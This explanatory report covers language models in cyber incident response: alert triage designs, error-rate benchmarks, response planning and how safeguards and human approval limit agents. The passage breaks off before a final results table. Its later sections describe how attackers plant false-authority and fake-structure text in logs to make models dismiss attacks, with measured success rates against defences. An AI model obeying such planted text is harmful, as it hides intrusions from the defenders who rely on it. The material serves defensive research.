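# Language Models in Cyber Incident Response: Security Risks and Human Oversight

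## What do language models do in incident response?

Incident response is the work of finding attacks on an organisation's computer systems, stopping them and repairing the damage. In larger organisations, this is usually done by a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that monitor the systems for attacks. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, makers of security software have built language models into the tools these teams use. The models sort warnings, search logs and draft reports, and some products now lock user accounts without human approval.

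The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a general guide to incident response. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as anything observable that happens on a computing system, such as a user's attempt to log in. Very few events are incidents, which the guide defines as occurrences that, without lawful authority, harm or are about to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or that break the law or security policy.

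The 2012 edition described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review. Incidents were relatively rare then, and teams usually finished handling one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. Nelson and colleagues therefore replace the cycle with three functions, Detect, Respond and Recover, supported by continuous preparation. They also advise teams to share lessons as soon as they learn them.

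### One suspicious login

In an invented example, an accounts clerk at a company in Manchester signs in to her email at 9.02 one morning. At 9.31, somebody signs in to the same account from Singapore with the correct password.

Both logins leave a record. The company's systems send these records, called telemetry, to a SIEM (security information and event management) platform, which collects logs in one place so that analysts can search them and write rules to check them. One common rule compares the distance between two logins with the time between them. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at 500 miles and a time too short for anyone to make the journey. The Singapore login triggers this rule, and the SIEM raises an alert, a notice that some activity may be an attack.

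If the intruder had started with the clerk's laptop, the first alert would probably have come from endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each laptop and server that records which programs run there and can cut the machine off from the network. Endpoint alerts are the most common trigger for a response in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), reported by 86 per cent of respondents, followed by automated SIEM alerts at 78 per cent and reports from users at 77 per cent.

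Fixed rules still do much of the detection, though models can help write them. *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) describes a Google agent, in preview, that turns reports of new attack methods into detection rules and tests those rules on synthetic events.

The next step is triage, in which an analyst closes the alert as harmless or passes it on for investigation. If the clerk is using a VPN, a service that routes her traffic through another country, the alert is a false positive, meaning that a tool has treated harmless activity as an attack. If a thief has her password and the analyst closes the alert, the result is a false negative, an attack treated as harmless. To judge whether the login is really hers, the analyst looks up whether the account has used that network before, which device signed in, and whether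 the login passed a second check, such as a code sent to her phone.

A model can now make those lookups. In CORTEX, a research system, one language-model agent chooses the kinds of checks that fit the alert. Other agents query the logs and user records, and a final agent weighs the results and writes a verdict with its evidence. If any line of checks points to an attack, the system escalates the alert. CORTEX took a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45 seconds for a single agent with the same tools.

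If the alert goes through, the next step is to investigate what the intruder did after 9.31: which messages they opened, whether they set up a rule to forward invoices and whether they tried the same password elsewhere. Much of this work involves searching logs, and models can write and refine the queries. They can also explain an obscure command in ordinary language and reconstruct the order in which programs started one another.

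Containment stops the attack from spreading. Responders can disable the clerk's account, end its open sessions and force a new password. If her laptop carries malicious software, the EDR tool can isolate the laptop. Many SOCs automate such steps with SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), official guidance summarised by SecurityWeek, describes a SOAR platform as applying predefined playbooks and drawing on data the SIEM has collected. A model can choose the playbook or write the command itself. A wrong containment step does its own damage. For example, the clerk cannot run the payroll from a disabled account. Nelson and colleagues note that an organisation's leaders may keep the decision on high-impact steps, such as shutting down a critical service.

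During recovery, the clerk gets new credentials, an administrator deletes the forwarding rule, and the team restores anything the intruder altered before someone writes the report. *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella et al., 2025) lists uses for language models in these last stages: identifying the affected systems, generating scripts to roll back configurations, linking the incident to known traces of an attacker, and drafting the summary and lessons learned. Its setting is Locked Shields, a large international exercise in which defenders, called blue teams, protect the networks of a fictional country. The paper reviews what language models could do for such a team but does not measure how well they do it. Commercial products already offer some of these uses, including report writing.

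### Scripts and agents

A SOAR playbook is a script that takes the same steps in the same order every time. For the clerk's case, it might disable the account, open a ticket and email the manager if two logins are impossibly far apart and the second network is not a known VPN. Palo Alto Networks' *Key components and concepts*, documentation for the company's security agents, describes a playbook as a series of tasks in a predefined flow, whereas an agent receives a request and chooses from the actions assigned to it. An agent is a language model that selects and uses tools over several steps. If its first search shows that the Singapore address belongs to a hotel chain, it can then check whether the clerk has booked travel, even though nobody wrote that step down beforehand.

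In *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, Addington divides the history of automated incident response into three generations: hand-written scripts in the 2000s, SOAR playbooks from about 2015, and agents since 2024. Playbooks fail when an attack unfolds in a way their author didn't foresee. Agents handle the unforeseen better, but their output varies, they sometimes invent facts, and hostile text can steer them. A team can read a playbook in advance and know what it will do with a given alert. It can't predict an agent's result this way, though it can restrict the agent's tools and inspect the record afterwards.

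In practice, vendors mix agents and playbooks. Palo Alto's agents can call playbooks, and its playbooks can contain tasks for a model. In a version Google is previewing, agents gather evidence and reason about the alert, while fixed playbooks govern the response.

### Three degrees of authority

The harm a mistaken model can do depends largely on what it is allowed to do without human involvement. There are three broad arrangements, and products on sale in 2026 cover all of them.

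In some systems, the model only advises. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that by default waits five minutes after an alert, so that late records can arrive, and then investigates. It stops early if the alert looks low-risk. Otherwise it searches the logs, checks addresses and files against Google's threat intelligence, and revises its plan as results come in. The analyst receives a verdict (true or false positive), a confidence level, an explanation and suggested next steps. An investigation takes about 60 seconds on average. In the clerk's case, the agent would report that the login looks like an intrusion, and a person would disable the account. Customers can build further automation on top of the agent, and Ramsey and Chakravarty also promote it as a way to close alerts automatically.

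The model may act after a person approves. Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant security* states that sensitive actions need a user's explicit approval and never run automatically. The agent also cannot exceed the permissions of the person using it, and an audit record shows which agent ran each action and for whom. Under these rules, the agent would prepare the account suspension and an analyst would confirm it. The customer can mark which actions count as sensitive, and unmarked actions do not get the same check, so the protection depends on how actions are marked.

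The model may also act alone. Microsoft sells a Security Alert Triage Agent that starts whenever a supported alert appears. It began as a tool for phishing emails, and Microsoft has confirmed that it uses language models. The agent closes alerts it judges to be false positives and leaves incidents it judges real open for an analyst. Support for a few identity alerts is in preview, including one for an account that an attacker has broken into by trying common passwords across many users. The agent's permissions let it read security data and manage alerts, so it could not disable the clerk's account. But wrongly closing an alert can be harder to notice than wrongly locking an account, which brings a complaint within minutes. The error may go unnoticed until the intruder does something visible.

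Other products go as far as containment. Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking*, a July 2026 announcement, presents an agent for Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts that would handle the clerk's case from end to end. When its confidence that an attack is under way passes a set threshold, the agent suspends the account, forces a password reset and cuts off active sessions, in under two minutes on average and in as little as 21 seconds. Everything below the threshold goes to a human analyst. Blackpoint does not say outright that the model making the decision is a language model. Its figures also call for some caution, because the announcement refers to training on intelligence from "millions of protected accounts", while a press release from the same day gives the number as nearly a million (Blackpoint Cyber, 2026).

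Customers can often set how much authority a language model has to act on its own. According to CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*, the company's Charlotte AI takes no automated response actions by default. Customers choose which actions run automatically and which wait for approval.

*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, suggests that most customers are cautious about letting AI act alone. Prophet Security, which sells AI tools to SOCs, commissioned the survey, and the firm ViB collected the responses. Among respondents, 44 per cent have the AI recommend actions that a human carries out, and another 13 per cent restrict it to read-only triage. The remaining 43 per cent let it execute some actions alone, with 30 per cent allowing only low-risk actions and 13 per cent also allowing medium-risk ones. No respondent grants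 full unsupervised autonomy.

### Why teams adopt the tools

Security teams receive more alerts than they can investigate. In Kohgadai's survey, the median organisation receives about 100 a day, and a few very large ones pull the mean up to nearly 1,000. The average organisation leaves about 28 per cent of them uninvestigated. Sixty per cent of respondents said they had ignored an alert that turned out to put customer data, system uptime or the business at risk. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a paper from the SANS Institute, a security training company, reports more than 3,000 alerts a day, with nearly half going uninvestigated in many organisations. That daily figure is about thirty times Kohgadai's median, which suggests that the two sources describe organisations of different sizes or count different things as alerts. Neither is a safe figure for a typical SOC,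 but both sources report that a large share of alerts goes uninvestigated.

Skilled staff are also in short supply. Crowley's survey for SANS covered 444 practitioners and, separately, 69 security executives. Practitioners chose the lack of skilled staff as their top challenge more often than any other, though only 14 per cent did so. Only 32 per cent of practitioners said that management pays close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, compared with 59 per cent of executives. Security vendors paid for this survey too. Horizon3.ai is listed as the sponsor of one edition, and Dataminr's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) presents the same survey with Dataminr as sponsor.

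Attackers also move quickly. Security firms measure "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first foothold and the move to a second system. Kohgadai reports that CrowdStrike puts the 2025 average for criminal groups at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. Google's M-Trends 2026 report measured the time between a first break-in and the handover of access to a second group of attackers, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reports fell from eight hours to 22 seconds in three years. CrowdStrike and Google both sell products to counter fast attacks, and the fastest cases are a poor guide to typical ones, but the average breakout time is harder to dismiss. In Kohgadai's survey, an alert waits 55 minutes on average before an analyst picks it up, and a thorough investigation then takes about 75 minutes. At that pace, an intruder who needs 29 minutes reaches a second system before the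 analyst has started. Ramsey and Chakravarty say that Google's agent has investigated more than five million alerts, and that it does in 60 seconds what typically takes an analyst 30 minutes.

Two surveys suggest that somewhat over a third of SOCs were using AI in an organised way by mid-2026. Crowley found that 79 per cent of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, a figure that covers older statistical software as well as language models. Of all respondents, 36 per cent have made the tools part of a defined workflow, and 43 per cent use them outside one, often on an analyst's own initiative. In Kohgadai's survey, 40 per cent run AI in their SOC and 56 per cent are evaluating or piloting it. Both samples probably over-represent people interested in the subject.

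### When data reads like an instruction

Ordinary software keeps instructions and data apart. When an analyst searches the SIEM for a username, the program compares that name with the names in the logs. A properly written program will not run the name as a command, whatever characters it contains.

A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives the developer's standing instructions, the analyst's request, the alert and any log lines from the last search as one continuous text, and it computes its next words from all of it. Developers can mark some passages as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions found there. This makes the model less likely to follow them but doesn't guarantee that it won't, because the behavior is learned rather than enforced by a program. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text in material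 the model reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction instead of as data.

Language models often process text written by strangers, but incident response is unusual because the people under investigation wrote some of it. The Singapore intruder supplied part of the evidence, since a browser sends a description of itself when it connects and the log stores it. Intruders also choose the names of files they create and the subject lines of emails they send. If one of these fields contained an instruction to the investigator, a human analyst would take it as a strong sign of an attack, but a model might obey it and close the alert. If the model can also change firewall rules or disable accounts, the attacker may gain some influence over those actions too.

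Addington's threat model assumes an attacker who is already inside the network and can write log entries but cannot touch the model itself. Addington ran an agent on ten such cases, which were part of a test set of fifty. Wei and colleagues concede that CORTEX can be sensitive to prompt injection.

### How to count the errors

Recall and precision measure how well a tool sorts alerts. Recall is the share of real attacks that the tool flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks.

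Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts in a week and 20 of them are real attacks. A tool flags 50 alerts, of which 18 are real, so it has produced 32 false positives and 2 false negatives. Its recall is 18 out of 20, or 90 per cent, and its precision is 18 out of 50, or 36 per cent. Raising one tends to lower the other, because a tool that flags more alerts will usually catch more attacks but also waste more of the analysts' time on false positives.

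Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can mislead when attacks are rare. The tool in the example is right on 966 of the 1,000 alerts (96.6 per cent), but a tool that closed every alert unread would score 98 per cent and miss every attack. Real alert queues can be at least this lopsided. Wei and colleagues cite industry estimates that 40 to 45 per cent of alerts are false positives, but also academic work that puts the share near 99 per cent. CrowdStrike advertises over 98 per cent "decision accuracy" for its triage agent, which it defines as agreement with the decisions of its own expert team. The agent may well be very good, but a buyer cannot work out from this figure how many attacks it would miss.

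A metric's name may also not match what it measures. Wei and colleagues report that CORTEX cut the "false-positive rate" from 24.9 per cent, for a single agent with the same tools, to 14.2 per cent. They describe the rate as "computed on non-actionable predictions that disagree with ground truth". Read literally, this counts real attacks that the system dismissed, which most analysts would call false negatives. Their other main score, F1, combines precision and recall, and it rose from 0.66 to 0.78 on alerts that needed action. A tool could score 0.78 by missing few attacks but raising many false alarms, or by doing the reverse.

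## How often does the model get it wrong when nobody is trying to mislead it?

The error rate depends heavily on how the investigation is designed. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested one model on the same 1,247 alerts under six designs. The model closed 70 per cent of the attacks as harmless under the worst design and 3 per cent under the best.

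Nobody had tampered with the evidence in this test. In this and similar tests, models treat a search that returns no results as proof that nothing happened, stop investigating too soon, invent details, or propose a response that doesn't fit the network.

### Three attacks in a thousand alerts

In a hypothetical example, a SOC receives 1,000 alerts, of which 10 are attacks and 990 are false alarms. Its triage tool closes 90 per cent of the false alarms but also 30 per cent of the attacks, so it dismisses three real attacks.

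| | Closed by the tool | Left for analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 891 | 99 | 990 |
| Attacks | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 894 | 106 | 1,000 |

The queue falls from 1,000 alerts to 106, and 99.7 per cent of the closed alerts were harmless. But three of the ten attacks were also closed, and probably nobody will look at them again.

Accuracy again barely reflects the missed attacks. The tool scores 89.8 per cent, and one that closed the same false alarms but none of the attacks would score only 90.1 per cent. Spot checks may not reveal the problem either. An analyst who re-examined a random 100 of the 894 closed alerts would have only about a 30 per cent chance of finding any of the three attacks. A buyer needs separate figures for the share of attacks missed and the share of alerts left for analysts.

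### When a search finds nothing

Tsegai and colleagues report both numbers for their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, which replays four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM. The model starts with one alert, decides what to search for, and then closes or escalates the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belong to an attack, and 220 of those come from an intruder probing a web server for hidden directories or weak points in WordPress, a program for running websites. The main model was GPT-4.1, released in April 2025 and well behind the best models of late 2026.

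The researchers first tested five common agent designs. In the simplest, the model makes up to three searches and then answers. In the second, the result of each search guides the next. The third runs three such investigations and takes a majority vote. In the last two, the model reviews its own decision, in one by criticising it and in the other by writing and answering questions to check it.

The simplest design did best but still missed 40.4 per cent of the attacks. The design that used a majority vote missed 54.2 per cent. The one that used checking questions missed 70.2 per cent, although it processed more than six times as much text per alert as the simplest design.

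Empty searches explain much of these results. Depending on the design, between 97 and 208 of the 225 attack investigations included at least one search that returned no records. The design that let each result guide the next search closed 98.6 per cent of attacks when none of its searches returned records, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one did.

Across the five designs, the model closed 1,148 alerts without having found a single record, and 211 of them (18.4 per cent) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0 per cent of the whole sample, so closing an alert after finding nothing was no more reliable than closing one at random. An empty result shows only that one search found nothing. If an agent looks for a forwarding rule in the Manchester clerk's mailbox but searches the wrong ten minutes, it doesn't learn whether the rule was created at another time. These figures don't prove that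 finding no records caused the model to miss attacks, since attacks that leave few other records may be harder to recognise anyway. But 199 of the 225 attacks were caught by at least one of the five designs, so the evidence was usually available.

The agents also stopped early when closing alerts. In four of the five designs, the model had found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one. Closing ought to require more evidence, because an analyst reviews escalated alerts but may not review closed ones.

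Asking the model to check its own decisions introduced more errors than it fixed. Self-criticism corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and the checking questions corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. In 74 of the 95 decisions that self-criticism reversed, the model reached a different answer from the same evidence, without retrieving any new records.

### A stricter rule for closing alerts

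Tsegai and colleagues then designed their own system, AIDA, to address these failures. One agent, the Strategist, decides what to search for. An ordinary program runs each search and notes whether it found records, found nothing or failed to run. The Strategist must then commit to a verdict and cite its evidence. A second agent, the Adversary, sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A third, the Judge, decides the case or sends it back for more evidence, for up to three rounds. To close an alert, the Judge needs either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a search thorough enough to justify closing it.

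On the same alerts with the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks, or 3.1 per cent. Four of the seven misses were among the only ten attack investigations in which a search returned nothing. AIDA sent 18.4 per cent of alerts to analysts, more than the 8.5 to 14.0 per cent sent by the other designs. A perfect tool would have sent 18.0 per cent, the share of alerts that were real attacks. Only about 12 of the roughly 230 alerts that AIDA passed on were false alarms. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents.

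Whether the debate between agents produced the gain is less clear. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone and the full system each missed 4 of 54 attacks. The extra agents cut false alarms from five to one, but the full system used more than five times as much text, and the overall difference was too small to rule out chance. Most of the gain probably came from the first agent's searches and instructions. Those instructions include a warning that a lack of related events is not evidence that a scanning alert is harmless. Nearly all the attacks in the sample were scans, and the team had tuned the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario.

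AIDA did perform well in a second scenario with more varied attacks, missing 1 of 20. In the case it missed, the Strategist searched for a web path that appeared only once in the logs and got back only the alert it had started from. All three agents then agreed to close it.

AIDA's precision of 95 per cent is also partly due to the high share of attacks in the sample. If it had the same error rates on the invented queue of 1,000 alerts, it would escalate about 21, of which 10 would be attacks, and its precision would be around 45 per cent. That would still be a very good result for an analyst who would otherwise have to review all 1,000.

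### A verdict with and without the logs

Models can do even worse when they judge an alert without looking anything up. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested four small models at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. They invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with 30 minutes of web server logs. One set of logs contained an attack that included password guessing, and the other contained none.

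At first, each model saw only the alert and a short overview of the logs, such as the number of events and the busiest addresses. In 400 runs on the attack logs, 100 per model, no model called the alert malicious. The researchers write that the models wrongly called it benign, but their results table lists the answer as "uncertain" in 264 runs. An uncertain alert still goes to an analyst, so the models dismissed the attack in 34 per cent of runs. Most of those dismissals came from Gemma 3, which called every alert benign whatever the evidence.

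The researchers then split the work into steps. The model first chose from a short list of prepared searches and added its own keyword search, and ordinary code ran them. In separate calls, the model summarised the results and gave a verdict or requested one more round. With this workflow, the same four models classified the attack as malicious in 81 to 100 per cent of runs and dismissed it in only 7 of 400.

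On the harmless logs, the models made a false accusation in 2 of 400 runs, but they differed widely in how much work they would save analysts. Claude 3 Haiku closed the harmless alert 89 per cent of the time. GPT-5-mini, which had caught the attack in every run, answered "uncertain" in every run on the harmless logs, so an analyst would still have to check each false alarm.

The improvement is large, but the 100 runs per model all repeat a single case, so they measure how consistently a model gives the same answer and provide little evidence about other attacks. This attack was also fairly easy to spot, with 286 failed logins for one user from one address. The models had only an overview the first time, so the experiment shows the value of reading the logs more than the value of these particular steps.

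### Differences between models

Even with a good workflow, some models miss many attacks. When Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on other models, Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1, but Llama 3.1 8B found fewer than one attack in ten. GPT-OSS 120B, more than ten times the size of the Qwen model, missed 39 per cent of attacks. A SOC that changes the model in its triage tool has to test the tool again.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models on SIABench, a set of 25 investigations from platforms that train junior analysts. Each investigation supplies files, such as captured network traffic or a copy of a computer's memory, and asks about nine questions on average. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, correctly answered an average of 82 per cent of the questions per investigation, but got every question right in only 8 of the 25. GPT-5 averaged 81 per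 cent and got every question right in 5 investigations. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 7 per cent and did not get every question right in any investigation.

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o gave up on about a quarter of all questions, typically after four or five failed attempts. o3-mini almost never gave up, but it answered 58 per cent of the questions wrongly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 also rarely gave up, and they answered 11 and 15 per cent wrongly. Giving up is the safer failure in a SOC, because an analyst can see that the work is unfinished. Some wrong answers came from shallow analysis. When asked which address had scanned the network, weaker models picked the one with the most traffic, while stronger models looked for the pattern a scan leaves. Some models fabricated answers. Early mistakes also caused later ones, as when a model that failed to extract a malicious PDF from the traffic could not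 answer later questions about that PDF.

Jajodia and colleagues also tested triage, giving the model each alert together with the matching network traffic. On 100 alerts, half of them attacks, GPT-5 caught 48 of the 50 attacks and recognised all 50 false alarms. GPT-4o-mini caught 43 attacks and recognised 32 false alarms. On a smaller second set, each of the four models tested found 4 of the 5 attacks. These scores are far better than those of the five common designs in ALERT-BENCH. One likely reason is that the models did not have to find the evidence themselves, though GPT-5 is also newer than GPT-4.1.

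Newer agents find much more. In *LEGION* (2026), a November benchmark in which attacks leave few traces in the logs, frontier agents reported 91 to 96 per cent of the findings they should have. But only 61 to 72 per cent of the entries in their lists of attack indicators (the technical traces that identify an intrusion) were correct. A responder who blocked everything on such a list would block three or four wrong items in every ten.

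Long intrusions by skilled attackers remain harder for models to investigate. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 56 such attacks and varied which logs were available to create 370 cases. On average, eleven models retrieved enough evidence to establish 44.3 per cent of the attack actions that the logs could reveal. They often left that evidence out of their reports, where the cited records established only 25.0 per cent. An analyst who relied on the citations would therefore miss much of the attack.

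### Response plans that do not fit the network

A model can identify an attack correctly and still recommend the wrong response. For the clerk's stolen password, it might suggest changing the settings of a VPN server that the company doesn't run.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu try to filter out such steps in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, presented at a security conference in February 2026. They call an action hallucinated if it doesn't shorten the expected time to recovery, whereas the word usually refers to an invented fact.

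Their method starts with training. The researchers ran attacks on a test network and built 500 examples that pair an incident with a suitable response. They used two large models to expand the set to 68,000 examples, then trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on it. Before this training, the model chose the right type of action most of the time, but its specific action matched the reference answer in only 16 per cent of cases. Training raised this to 89 per cent, mostly by teaching the model the style of the reference actions.

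For each incident, the system extracts identifiers from the logs, such as the catalogue number of a software flaw, and looks them up in threat databases. The model can then recommend the fix for that particular flaw, when it might otherwise suggest only that the team isolate the machine.

The model then proposes three possible next actions and simulates the rest of the recovery three times for each. After every simulated step, it predicts the team's progress in containing the attack, assessing it, preserving evidence, evicting the intruder, hardening the system and restoring services. The system chooses the action with the shortest average predicted recovery. It should therefore avoid useless actions, which add time without advancing the recovery.

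Hammar and colleagues prove that the chosen action will be useful under certain conditions. At least one of the proposed actions must be useful, the simulations must be numerous enough for their average to be reliable, and the recovery times must be finite. The model's predictions must also be accurate enough to satisfy this inequality:

δ > 2η × J × (J′ + 1)

Here δ is the smallest reduction in expected recovery time that any useful action brings. η is the model's largest error in predicting what an action will do, on a scale from 0 to 2. J is the longest expected recovery time in reality, and J′ is the longest the model predicts.

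This condition is demanding. If J and J′ are both 15 units and a useful action saves at least 1 unit, η must be below 1/480, or about 0.002, so the predictions must be almost perfect. The researchers acknowledge that δ and η are probably unknown in practice and offer a procedure for estimating them from past incidents.

The filter can't help if every proposed action is useless. If each action has a probability h of being useless, the probability that all N are useless is h to the power N, which shrinks quickly as N grows. This assumes that the proposals fail independently, but a model that has misread the logs may repeat the mistake in every proposal. The team also has to estimate h from a sample. With 30 sampled actions, it must add about 28 percentage points to the observed rate to be 99 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher. If 20 per cent of the sample were useless, the upper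 limit would be 48 per cent for the probability that one proposal is useless and about 11 per cent for the probability that three all are.

In tests on 25 incidents from public datasets, the method had an average recovery time of 13.46, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three much larger models. Recovery time here is a count of actions, in which each action adds one unit, or two if it includes unnecessary steps. The method therefore produced shorter plans, but the tests did not measure how long recovery would actually take. The method failed to restore the system in 3.0 per cent of cases, hardly better than Gemini's 3.3 per cent. Its average recovery time rose to 20.87 without the simulations and to 25.68 without the training. Removing the database lookups made little difference (14.68).

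In a second paper, *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026), Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu let the system reject all of its proposed actions. They also widen the definition of a hallucinated action to include actions that delay recovery, such as shutting down a component unrelated to the attack. The system predicts a recovery time for each of three proposed actions and turns the spread of those predictions into a consistency score between 0 and 1. The score is 1 if all three predictions are 5 units, and about 0.55 if they are 4, 5 and 6. If the score is 0.9 or lower, the system rejects the proposals, gets feedback from an expert or a virtual copy of the network, and tries again.

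The researchers set the threshold using 100 sets of proposals from which the system would have picked a hallucinated action. They prove that, with this threshold, the system will let through at most 5 per cent of such cases. The proof assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as those 100, which may not hold for an organisation with a different network or different attackers. Proposals that are all wrong but have similar predicted times will also pass the check.

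In the experiments, letting the system decline to choose an action cut the probability of a hallucinated action from 6 to 2 per cent, and the average recovery time fell to 12.02. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary. The feedback explained why a proposed action would or would not work, so a SOC would need an expert or an accurate copy of its network on hand during an incident to get the same benefit.

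## Can attackers mislead the model through the evidence it reads?

In tests, text planted in the evidence often misleads the model. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, gave a small OpenAI model logs of attacks, each containing text that falsely claimed to come from the security team. With no defence in place, the model labelled 68 per cent of the attacks harmless. In other tests, success rates range from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the model and on how the analyst words the request. Real attackers have started to put such text into malicious files and emails, but the published attacks through logs are demonstrations by researchers.

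Injected text can also lead an agent to run commands. But a wrong label, summary or piece of advice does harm even if the model can't act, because a person or another program will rely on it.

### Evidence that outsiders write

An attacker who plants instructions in a document or web page has to get somebody to open it, but an outsider can write text into a company's security logs just by sending it traffic, without an account or any access to its network. A web server records the address each visitor requests and the browser's description of itself, and a login service records the username somebody typed, even if the login fails. Blocking the traffic doesn't necessarily keep the text out of the logs. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) describes laboratory tests in which a security service correctly blocked a request, but the text stayed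 in the log for an agent to read.

The defender has to read fields that an outsider can write. In many attacks on websites, the malicious part is the requested address itself, so a tool that discarded all those fields would discard much of the evidence. Pandey and Bhujang point out that a single request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it.

Some fields are harder to fake than others. The Singapore intruder in the Manchester clerk's case chose the browser description, but the email provider's system recorded the time, 9.31, and the network address of the connection. A human analyst knows that these details come from different sources, but in some tests, text an attacker wrote in one field has changed how a model reported another field that the attacker could not write.

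### False authority and fake structure

Pandey and Bhujang divide misleading text into four classes:

- A direct order tells the model to disregard its instructions.
- False authority presents the text as a note from somebody the model should trust, such as a security administrator.
- Fake structure imitates the tool's own formatting, so that the log entry seems to have ended and an official conclusion seems to follow.
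- A disguised order looks like encoded or machine-generated text.

The researchers wrote a program that generated 200 logs for each of three tasks. In each set, 120 logs recorded attacks, such as attempts to guess passwords or break into a database, and 80 were harmless. They added one class of misleading text to every attack log and gave the logs to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Depending on the task, the model labelled each log, summarised it or recommended a response.

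They repeated each test with four levels of protection. The first had no defence, and the log went straight into the request. The second used tags to mark each field and instructions that described the contents as untrusted data. The third kept the tags and added a keyword filter to remove phrases that looked like injected text. The fourth kept the tags, dropped the filter and limited the output to a few labels or prewritten sentences. With four classes and three tasks, this made 48 conditions.

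The table gives the percentage of the 120 attack logs for which false authority or fake structure succeeded.

| Task | Misleading text | No defence | Marked fields | Keyword filter | Limited output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | False authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Label | Fake structure | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summary | False authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summary | Fake structure | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
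| Advice | False authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Advice | Fake structure | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

Direct orders in the evidence never made the model label an attack harmless, whatever the defence, but they did corrupt up to 15 per cent of summaries and 9 per cent of recommendations. Disguised orders failed in every condition.

The failed attacks also serve as a control. When the added text was a direct order, the model labelled none of the 120 attacks harmless, so it could evidently recognise them. False authority must therefore explain most or all of the 68 per cent. Pandey and Bhujang think the model still detects the signs of an attack but gives them less weight when someone in apparent authority has vouched for the entry.

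Averaged over all classes and tasks, the attack success rate was 26.6 per cent with no defence, 17.3 per cent with marked fields, 13.2 per cent with the keyword filter and 11.8 per cent with limited output. These averages understate the problem because half the attacks in them almost never work, and an attacker who knows which classes work has no reason to use the others. For false authority and fake structure alone, the rate falls from about 50 per cent with no defence to about 24 per cent with limited output.

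Limiting the output was sometimes less effective than marking fields. When the model labelled logs, false authority succeeded 15 per cent of the time with marked fields and 33 per cent with limited output. The margin of error is 7 to 9 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the limit comes too late, after the model has already read the claim and treated it as true. They did not test the keyword filter and limited output together. They also don't report results for the 80 harmless logs, so it is unknown how often these defences cause false alarms.

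The model also judged each log separately, whereas an intrusion usually leaves many records. Suppose an intruder leaves five log entries and the model has a 68 per cent chance of dismissing each one. If the errors are independent, it will dismiss all five only about 15 per cent of the time. But the errors may not be independent, because a model that reads the five entries together might apply one false assurance to all of them.

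### Summaries that leave out the attack

A summary can mislead without containing a false statement. In the clerk's case, a model could report that she logged in successfully twice that morning, both times with the correct password, without mentioning Singapore.

A SOC might try to catch bad summaries with a program that looks for the word "benign" whenever another tool has rated the event as serious. This check would have missed most of the corrupted summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment. With fake structure and no defence, 96 per cent of summaries were corrupted, but the results table records no explicit benign label among them. Instead, the model left out the attack, described it in milder terms or concluded that no action was needed. Across all four classes with no defence, about 182 of 480 summaries were corrupted, and only about 8 contained the label. The true number of labels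 may be slightly higher, because the paper's example of a corrupted summary calls the traffic benign.

Pandey and Bhujang recommend that tools record which field each piece of text came from and require the model to cite the fields that support any benign verdict. An analyst could then see when a benign verdict relies on text the visitor typed. The researchers also want a person to review any summary before it stops an alert from being escalated.

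### How the analyst words the request

*The Dark Side of Autonomy*, which Nakajima presented at the Black Hat Asia conference in 2026, describes tests of an agent that investigates computers after a break-in. The agent used Velociraptor, a tool for collecting records from many machines, to check a Windows computer for scheduled tasks, which are programs set to run automatically. Intruders often use these tasks to keep their access. In this scenario, the intruder already controlled the computer and had planted text in a scheduled task, using false authority and fake structure to try to make the agent report that it had found no threat.

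Nakajima, who works on incident response at NTT DATA, tested four models with four ways of asking for the same check, running 50 trials of each combination. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the planted text succeeded.

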